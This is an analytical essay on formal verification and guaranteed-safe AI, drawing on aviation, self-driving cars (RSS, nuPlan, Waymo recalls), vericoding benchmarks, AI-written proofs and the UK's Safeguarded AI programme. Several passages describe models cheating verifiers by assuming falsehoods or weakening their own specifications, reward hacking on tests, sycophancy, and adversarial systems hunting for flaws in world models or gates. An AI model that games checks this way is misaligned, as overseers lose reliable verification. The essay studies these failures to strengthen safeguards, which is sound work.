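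A proof that is correct for exact numbers can fail on the computer that runs the network, because the computer rounds. Suppose a verifier proves that the right label's score always beats the runner-up's by at least 0.0000001, but rounding can shift each score by up to 0.000001. The lead could then become a deficit of 0.0000019, and the network would pick the wrong label.

Engineers can fix the rounding problem by including rounding in the model, or by requiring a lead larger than the worst rounding error. Either fix makes verification harder, and some networks that used to pass will fail. But engineers can remove this fault once they know about it, unlike a wrong assumption about how people will behave.

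### Flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw even though its computers had followed their rules exactly, and two of the 70 people on board were killed.

A landing aircraft slows down partly by raising spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, and by reversing the engines' thrust. Doing either in flight can be disastrous. Two years earlier, a Boeing 767 over Thailand had crashed after one engine went into reverse, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's software therefore released the spoilers only if

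(left load ≥ 6.3 tonnes and right load ≥ 6.3 tonnes) or wheel speed > 72 knots,

where the loads are those on the two main legs of the landing gear. Reverse thrust required the first condition. The pilots couldn't override either rule.

In Warsaw the pilots expected a crosswind and leaned the aircraft into it, so the right wheels touched down first. The left leg carried no weight, and the wheels slid on the wet runway without turning fast enough, so the aircraft was still flying according to the rule. The braking systems started to work only when the left wheels came down about nine seconds later, after the aircraft had used more than half of the 2,800-metre runway. The rule was only one of several causes, as the investigators also blamed the crew's high speed and out-of-date information about the wind.

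Engineers could have proved that the software implemented this rule. The error was in treating weight and wheel speed as evidence that the plane was on the ground, which works on a dry runway with the wings level. Loosening the rule would have brought back some of the danger it was meant to prevent.

The rule also looked safer than it was because it had two tests for a landing, but both could fail for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual calculation for backups. If two components fail independently, each at most once in n uses, they fail together at most once in n². By that calculation, if each of the A320's tests missed one landing in 1,000, both would miss the same landing one time in a million. The calculation didn't apply because the failures weren't independent, since the same storm brought both the wind and the water.

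### Dickson's critique and Omohundro's reply

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of guaranteed safe AI that generalises from cases like these. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. By that estimate, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

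He lists five limitations, and Omohundro answered him at length in the discussion that followed.

| Dickson's limitation | Omohundro's position | Whose problem it is |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs cover only rough approximations of the physical world, for short periods | Physics and engineering already have precise models of everyday conditions | All engineering |
| The worst AI threats are too complex to model | People should design systems so that they can verify them | Mostly proofs |
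| Nobody can collect detailed enough data about starting conditions | A proof doesn't have to simulate every detail | Any method that relies on detailed prediction |
| AI won't help enough until it is already dangerous | AI theorem provers will soon make proofs fast and cheap | Proofs |
| Someone must inspect a machine to know that a proof describes it | Anyone can check a proof without trusting its author | All certification |

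Omohundro argues that known physics covers everything in ordinary life, leaving out only extremes such as black holes. Others in the discussion replied that nobody can work out how water freezes under pressure from the basic equations of physics. Engineers rely on measured, higher-level models instead. Their reply seems stronger, because a verifier would also have to use those models, with whatever errors they contain. But someone who designs a bridge without a proof uses the same models, so this limitation doesn't favour testing over proof.

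Dalrymple and colleagues make a broader version of this defence, arguing that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That's true, but a proof accounts only for what someone wrote down. A thousand test landings would probably include some on wet runways, even if nobody had thought to put water in the model. If an assumption turns out to be false, the theorem no longer guarantees anything, and we can't tell from it whether the result will be slightly worse or catastrophic.

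Omohundro has a good answer on starting conditions. A weight on a spring keeps the same total energy E if there is no friction, so its distance x from the rest position always satisfies

|x| ≤ √(2E/k),

where k is the stiffness of the spring. If k is 200 newtons per metre and E is at most 1 joule, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from rest. Nobody has to know where it started or simulate its motion. The proof still assumes that the spring doesn't weaken and that nobody pushes the weight, and it is hard to think of a similar law for a person reading a chatbot's advice.

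Dickson's argument about complexity is strongest against the most ambitious proposals. He says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. But a DNA synthesiser can refuse sequences resembling those on a list without any such simulation. Dickson's argument doesn't rule out that narrower proposal, nor does it rule out secure logins or chips that switch themselves off.

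Two years on, the evidence partly supports both sides of the argument about AI assistance. In 2024 Omohundro reported that experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026. *The Prover Is the Judge* shows that AI agents can now write security software and get it verified by a prover. But Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, and doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications. The FrodoKEM mistake was in the specification, and *The Prover Is the Judge* makes people responsible for checking the specification against the published standard.

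The need for inspection is a problem for every kind of certificate. A lift's safety certificate, for example, depends on someone checking that the installed lift matches the drawings. That dependence weakens the claim that proofs remove the need for trust. Anyone can check a proof about a chatbot, but an online user can't easily tell whether the company is running the chatbot that the proof describes.

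Another objection from the discussion is that design rules may not hold against adversaries. The rules for bridges work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. An adversarial AI system could search for a design that satisfies every rule but still collapses. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice isn't ready for such adversaries, and he wants proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of them. That class is hard to specify. seL4's confidentiality proof, for example, covered every program that could read memory, but attackers got around it by measuring time with a clock.

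### The chance that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues don't assume that the world model will be perfect, and they give a formula for the effect of errors. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most q. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Take q to be one in a million, and suppose the system acts ten times a second.

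| Steps | Running time | Guaranteed probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 99% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | 12 days | 0.005% |

These are minimums. A wrong prediction often does no harm, so the true probability could be much higher, but the proof can't promise more.

The formula is also valid only if q limits the chance of an error at each step whatever happened at earlier steps. Suppose a model does a million runs of a million steps each and goes wrong once in every run, always at a different step. Each step goes wrong in only one run in a million, yet every run fails. If q limits only the chance of an error at each step averaged over all histories, the guaranteed chance of a run without errors is 1 − nq, which is zero in this example.

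Like the synthesiser's error rate, q has to be estimated from observation, because no proof inside the model can show how often the model is wrong. To guarantee 99% over a million steps, q must be about one in 100 million. By the rule for tests without failures, supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes about 300 million steps without a model error. That is nearly a year of continuous operation for a guarantee that lasts 28 hours. At these levels of guarantee and confidence, the observation always has to last about 300 times as long as the guarantee. A fleet of 300 identical machines could support a one-year guarantee for one machine after a year of observation, provided they met the same conditions as that machine and someone noticed every error. A well-tested theory of the system can replace some of this observation.

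Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shortening the period that each guarantee covers. The system would run for a limited time and then stop, or switch to a safe mode, unless it passed verification again. This keeps n small and makes each proof easier. But a hundred consecutive 99% guarantees still give about a 37% chance that all of them hold if they all use the same world model. The breaks reduce the total risk only if people use them to compare the model with what happened and correct it.

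This analysis assumes that the model's errors are accidental. If a system searches for those errors, as it could search for errors in a learned guardrail, q can be far higher than the value measured during ordinary operation.

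## Written rules and simulator scores in automated driving

Self-driving cars have to follow written rules on roads that nobody controls, and enough of them now carry passengers for us to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Engineers have also tested rule-based and learned driving software in the same simulated traffic. Few other fields combine a formal rule, simulator scores and a large record of real use.

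### A formula for a safe gap

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules meant to guarantee that a car following them never causes an accident. No rule can keep a car out of every accident, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They start from the legal duty to take reasonable care and turn five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where it can't see far, and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

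The first rule becomes a minimum gap. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car, which hasn't yet responded, is still accelerating. The gap has to be long enough for the rear car to stop anyway:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at no less than b, and the front car brakes at no more than B.

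Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap therefore has to be 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres.

If worn tyres or a wet road reduce the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the gap has to be about 85 metres. A car that still kept the 63-metre gap would, in the worst case, hit the stopped car in front at 11.5 m/s, or about 41 km/h. The formula would still be correct, but the guarantee depends on the value of b, which someone has to measure on real tyres and roads.

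The proof works by induction. Two cars can't collide without first coming too close. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car still has just enough room to respond, so if it brakes as required, it either stops in time or regains a safe gap. The same argument applies the next time the gap gets too short. In heavier traffic, a car can calculate the limit that each neighbour places on its acceleration and stay within the strictest one, without analysing all the cars together.

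Later work made the rules more formal. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that Mobileye had expressed RSS in equations of motion but not in a formal logic, so nobody could derive the rules' logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, to prove that cars obeying the rules for movement along a lane don't collide. It also translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and added monitors that measure how closely a simulated car matches the model.

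The front car's braking is harder to establish because the rear car can't inspect its brakes. A higher value of B covers more cars but requires a longer gap. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example would be about 88 metres. Even 63 metres is more than three seconds of driving, and other drivers will move into a space that long. If every car is five metres long and keeps that gap, a lane carries about 1,070 cars an hour, compared with 1,600 at a two-second gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, which seems right because the values determine how much risk people accept and how well traffic flows.

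The gap rule also assumes that the car knows other cars' positions and speeds. To limit sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent systems be able to detect any object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one death per billion hours. Confirming that rate would otherwise take some 30 billion miles of driving. But the systems' errors may not be independent, since heavy rain can impair cameras and laser sensors together, just as the two landing tests on Flight 2904 failed in the same storm.

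RSS doesn't prescribe how a car chooses its path and speed. A learned system could make those choices, with RSS as a shield that brakes the car when the gap gets too short.

### Scores in simulated traffic

A car's planner is the software that chooses its path and speed. nuPlan, a benchmark based on human driving recorded in four cities, scores planners in three tests. In the open-loop test, the planner predicts what the recorded driver did next, and its prediction doesn't change what happens in the recording. In the two closed-loop tests, the planner drives a simulated car. The surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements in one and responds to the simulated car in the other.

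*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports the results of a public competition on nuPlan. The winner, a mostly rule-based planner with learned refinements, averaged 0.895 over the three tests and did best in closed loop. The next three teams started from learned models and added an optimiser (0.875), collision checks (0.848) or game theory (0.829). All four combined learned and written parts, so the competition provides little evidence about how pure rules compare with pure learning.

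The ranking of rule-based and learned planners depends heavily on the test. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner and colleagues, 2023) found that rule-based planning did well in closed loop, while networks trained to forecast what a recorded driver would do did poorly. Learned methods scored relatively well in open loop.

Suppose a network steers 10 centimetres too far towards the kerb every second. An open-loop test starts each prediction from the recorded driver's position, so a one-second forecast is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the car starts each second where the last one left it, so after ten seconds it is a metre off course. It may then be in a position that no recorded driver was ever in, where the network has no example to imitate. A rule-based planner that stays behind a slow lorry would drive safely,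 but its prediction would be badly wrong if the recorded driver overtook the lorry.

Dauner and colleagues built a planner on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. They then added a learned forecast. They conclude that good long-term planning doesn't require accurate forecasts of what a human driver would do. They would judge those forecasts only over a short period, such as two seconds.

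Closed-loop scores also have faults. Dauner and colleagues note that objects can suddenly appear in front of the simulated car if the planner drives faster than the recorded human did. nuPlan's responsive traffic also follows the Intelligent Driver Model, so a planner built on the same formula shares assumptions with the cars around it, which may have improved its score.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a more general objection to simulators: one that is accurate for one planner may not be accurate for another. Suppose a simulator predicts one planner's real accident rate to within one in a billion. Developers then switch to a new planner that, once in 100 million times, makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the simulated drivers don't get confused, the simulator misses a risk ten times larger than its supposed error. The same problem affects any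 learned system that developers keep changing and testing in the same simulator.

Rule-based planners did worse in later tests with unusual situations. In 2024, Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues published interPlan, a benchmark that adds difficult and rare scenarios to nuPlan's mostly ordinary driving. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners they tested could get through these scenarios safely. Their best results came from a hybrid in which a language model chose the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner carried it out. The original nuPlan result is therefore good evidence that written rules can handle routine traffic, but not that they can handle situations their writers didn't expect.

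### What the cars on the road use

Dauner and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that developers had already demonstrated learned planners on real roads, and that demonstrating rule-based planners there remained a significant challenge. The industry has since moved further towards learning. Tesla describes its driving software as a neural network trained end to end, from camera images to steering and braking. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, has described a system built around a large learned model, with a separate layer that checks the paths the model proposes. Neither company publishes enough detail for outsiders to tell how many hand-written rules remain.

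Some written limits appear in recall documents. According to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), after Waymo's software let cars drive into standing water, the company tightened limits on the weather in which they could operate and updated their maps while it worked on a full remedy. Such a limit doesn't require the car to recognise a flooded road.

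Public data can't be used to determine whether cars that rely more on written checks crash less often. Only a few operators publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, according to the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026).

### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

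| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's figures come from crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and include crashes that other drivers caused. The benchmark comes from police records and estimates of the miles people drove. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because by NHTSA's estimate the police never hear about 32% of them. Without this last adjustment, the benchmark would be multiplied by 0.68, and Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the benchmark.

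Other researchers find smaller or similar differences. Jang cites a 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo lists the institute among its research partners, so the study is not entirely independent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison over 25.3 million miles that used insurance claims instead of police reports. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent cars that have driver-assistance systems, they were 86% and 90% lower.

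Some of the difference in injuries arises because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, according to Jang. In the crashes the preprint compares, someone was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. The figure for driverless cars with a passenger was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. Empty cars put fewer people at risk, but that isn't evidence that the software drives well. The airbag figures probably depend less on who is in the car.

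Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers yet. US drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, which would mean only three or four over the distance Waymo has covered. Crash totals can also mislead when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in the city tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile fell.

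The types of crash are consistent with what a rule like RSS can and can't do. It can keep a car at a distance from the one in front, but it gives the car little control over the driver behind. Across all human drivers, the ratio of hitting to being hit in two-car rear-end crashes is one to one, because each crash has one of each. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang finds a ratio of 0.12, so they were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Waymo's own data show a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% in rear-end crashes. Jang considers whether abrupt braking might be causing people to run into the driverless cars and finds no sign of it. These results don't show how much written rules contributed, because a learned planner that keeps its distance could produce the same pattern.

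### Passing school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and stay stopped while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. One line captures most of the rule:

lights flashing or arm extended ⇒ speed = 0.

Yet in 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses in Austin and Atlanta and then drove past them. In one case in Austin, a student was crossing the street.

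Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. In November it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

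A rule-based executor would probably have prevented these violations. The car was already yielding to the bus, so a final check on its next movement would have had the necessary information. But such a check needs exceptions, for example when a police officer waves traffic past or a broken stop arm won't retract. If the planner decides when an exception applies, it can repeat the mistake.

The violations continued after the update, and at least one had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus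 with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. An executor that relied on the assistant's answer would have allowed the car to pass.

Investigators have not yet explained the rest. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the update. When the NTSB released its preliminary report on the January case, it had not determined a probable cause. Waymo told reporters that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

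Waymo also claims to do better around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who says human drivers commit more than 10,000 violations a year in the Austin district. Waymo had at least two dozen there by January 2026. But human drivers also meet far more school buses, so these totals don't show who does better unless we know how many buses each group encountered. The crash data don't help either, because they leave out cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone.

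Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after some drove into sections of freeway closed for construction. NHTSA's recall document attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. "Don't enter a closed lane" is as easy to write as the school-bus rule, and a check that always gave it priority might have prevented the first fault. It couldn't have prevented the second, because applying the rule requires detecting that the lane is closed.

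CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, after the fix, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem.

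This ban is also a written rule, but it is much easier to enforce because it depends only on the car's location. The Austin school district had proposed an equally simple rule when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. CBS News reports that, according to the district, Waymo refused. Such rules are reliable because they are crude, but they also prevent the company from making trips that would have been safe.

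### From roads to general-purpose AI

The results on learned planners don't transfer directly to methods that learn from preferences, such as RLHF. The networks that did badly in nuPlan learned by imitating recorded drivers, not from people's judgements about which of two manoeuvres was better. Their failure points to a risk in training a system on recorded behaviour and scoring it without letting it act. The same risk would apply to an office agent trained only on recordings of office work.

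Driving safety is also unusually easy to measure. People agree on what counts as a crash, miles can be counted, and human drivers have covered enough of them to provide a benchmark. A general-purpose assistant has no obvious equivalent of the mile, because a million requests to correct spelling and a million requests for medical advice carry very different risks. Nobody has counted how often human advisers cause harm in either case.

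A rule such as RSS can assume reasonable behaviour from other drivers because most of them don't want to crash. An attacker who knew the value of B in a car's formula could fit stronger brakes and stop more sharply than the formula assumes. This is a minor worry on the road, where attackers would put themselves in danger, but people who write prompt injections take no such risk. A good safety record in traffic is therefore weak evidence that similar rules would withstand deliberate attacks.

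In the school-bus recall, Waymo's feature for giving way to priority vehicles had not caused this problem until engineers changed the predictions it used. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was similar, in that a new training signal weakened another that had kept flattery in check. Developers of general-purpose models update them often, so they would need to retest a written rule whenever the component that supplies its facts changes, even if the rule stays the same.

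## What proofs cost and who would use them

Experts spent years verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, and few companies would pay for that much work to prove something about software they could test instead. AI is now cutting the cost. But even if proofs become cheap, people will choose a system with formal guarantees over a preference-trained one only if it is ready in time and does enough useful work.

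### The vericoding benchmark

In vericoding, a language model receives a formal specification and has to write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on this task in *A benchmark for vericoding*. Tegmark was on the team, and the results show how close AI had come by 2025 to writing the kind of code he and Omohundro want.

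The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the steps. The models usually had five attempts at a task and received the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Specifications | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 68% | 82% |
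| Verus (for programs in Rust) | 2,334 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 18% | 27% |

The success rates exclude specifications that failed quality checks and, for Lean, about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. The last column gives the headline results, which combine nine models. Anyone who pays to run all nine can get this higher rate, because the verifier identifies an answer that meets the specification. On most benchmarks, a combined rate would be misleading, because a user wouldn't know which of the nine answers to trust.

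On an older benchmark, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate rose in about a year from 68% with one model to 96% with several combined. The best single model reached 89%, which is still fast progress. But most of the vericoding tasks require only one function, and the solutions are typically under 100 lines.

### How weak specifications inflate the scores

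One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers. Its specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the inputs. If a translator accidentally left out the second requirement, a program that always returned 0 would pass with a valid proof.

In a random sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had solved the wrong problem. Some models also used cheats, such as telling the verifier to assume something false, from which any conclusion follows, but a screening program rejected those attempts.

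Scores fall further when models have to write the specifications themselves. *VeriScale* (2026) reports that after stronger tests were added to an existing benchmark of 189 problems, the share for which GPT-5.5 wrote correct code dropped from 97% to 86%, and the share for which it wrote an adequate specification dropped from 69% to 44%. The original tests had missed many of the faults, and even the best model in the comparison wrote adequate specifications for fewer than half of the problems. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark that counts a success only if the model's own specification covers every listed requirement and the verifier accepts the program.

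### Verified software in 2026

When people supply the statements to prove, models now do far better than in 2025. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once. Claude proved every lemma, with up to 30 attempts at each. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in easier collections. A surrounding program rejected any proof that left a gap, assumed its own conclusion or dropped a lemma.

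Iris has been public for about a decade, so Claude may have seen many of the human proofs during training. Experts had already chosen the definitions and divided the theory into lemmas, which is a large part of the work in a new project.

Estimates of the savings from AI vary widely. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days, four or five times faster than the estimated five or six months without AI. *The Prover Is the Judge* estimates that the cost of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool completed a verification project on the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, while a similar job had taken three people five months. The first two comparisons depend on guesses about how much time or money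 the work would have taken without AI, and the Signal tool may have benefited from the earlier work.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching, in 102 days. Their subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and they paid for cloud machines as well. But they wrote 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day, so their own time was probably the largest expense.

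In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but that AI couldn't yet prove it correct. By November, according to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents had moved the verified compiler CompCert into Lean in six weeks. The agents started from a compiler and a proof that people had spent years developing, so this doesn't show that AI could verify a new compiler as quickly.

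The largest project so far started from the fuzz tests that many software libraries already have. These tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") explains that Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Claude also found bugs that testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

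The proofs are 180 million lines long according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and a billion lines long according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Either way, they are far too long for people to read, but a proof checker called Rocq checked them. "Does not crash" is a weak specification, since an image decoder that turned every picture into a blank square would satisfy it. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a modelled version of Linux.

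Google DeepMind aimed for a stronger specification when its researchers and AI agents verified a compiled version of the library that encrypts Signal's messages, as Tom's Hardware describes in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The agents produced about 1.2 million lines on the mathematics of the encryption and 5.3 million connecting it to the processor's instructions. The researchers report that most of their effort went into specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The proof is in the spec*. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but DeepMind's account supports their conclusion.

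### Why mathematics is a different case

AI has produced more striking proofs in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean FRO expressed full confidence in it after checking it.

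Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means long before anyone proved it. Once they confirm that the Lean version means the same thing, a valid proof answers the question. With software, Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*, someone first has to write down how the program should behave, and it may still fail in ways the designers never considered. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that AI can find very long proofs, but little evidence that it can decide what a company's software should do.

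### Hatfield-Dodds's objection

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he welcomes formal verification as one method among several but disputes three larger claims about it. Two of his objections concern the size of neural networks and the accuracy of world models. He says, for example, that proving synthesised DNA safe for people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would prefer researchers to work out directly what could go wrong and why.

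His third objection is to some people's hope that AI will write verified software that society can use instead of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software, but doesn't think human-readable programs will outperform machine learning at what it does best. People should use the programs wherever they are good enough. They will go on using learned systems for everything else, and someone will still have to make those systems safe.

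He also doubts that AI tools will remain tools. A user could ask one for the best action, written as a series of commands for a robot. A few lines of code that run the commands and then ask again would turn the tool into an agent.

Supporters can reply that a learned model can do the work instead of the verified program, behind a verification gate, so people lose only what the gate blocks and the time it takes to check. And if the robot accepts only commands with a valid certificate, it doesn't matter whether a tool or an agent sent them. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, adds that a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to write programs that work only on those tests, but such programs wouldn't earn it a reward for valid proofs.

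This is a good reply for tasks where people can write the gate's specification, such as keeping a factory robot out of certain areas. But nobody knows how to specify which of a medical assistant's replies are sound, so making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce Hatfield-Dodds's remaining problem there. The argument about training also requires a specification that the model can't weaken. If the model writes its own specification, weakening it may be easier than writing a correct program.

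### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The UK's £59m Safeguarded AI programme started in 2024 and set out to build a verified "gatekeeper" for AI. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through such a gatekeeper. The plan under Dalrymple included £18m for a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning, and a search for organisations that would use the gatekeeper in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

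In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have rejected every team. Ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities without special funding.

ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and moved the focus to cybersecurity, though first-phase projects continued. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, but ARIA said this assumption had proved false because of the pace of AI progress.

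Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in a thesis that replaces Dalrymple's. The £18m will now go to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and she emphasises making society more resilient. Teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a red team will attack the results.

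This could be read as a retreat from replacing learned preferences. The programme began with a proposal for how people should deploy powerful AI, but its first products will be secure software that is useful however people deploy AI. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a verified firewall, which could protect a power station from an attacker who uses AI but wouldn't restrict the AI systems that the station's owner chooses to run.

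On the other reading, ARIA is building the same thing faster. A gatekeeper needs a language for world models, software that can check enormous proofs, and ways for people to audit specifications. ARIA now funds this work, while AI companies pay for the models that will use it. According to the new thesis, ARIA still hopes to extend the methods to power grids and medical devices.

The second reading fits the technical work, but the first fits the programme's purpose better. ARIA gave up on reaching consensus in time because AI was advancing quickly and developers were releasing it openly, not because a gatekeeper had failed a test. The programme's history therefore doesn't show that gatekeepers can't work, but ARIA did give up an early chance to demonstrate a working one when it ended the second phase.

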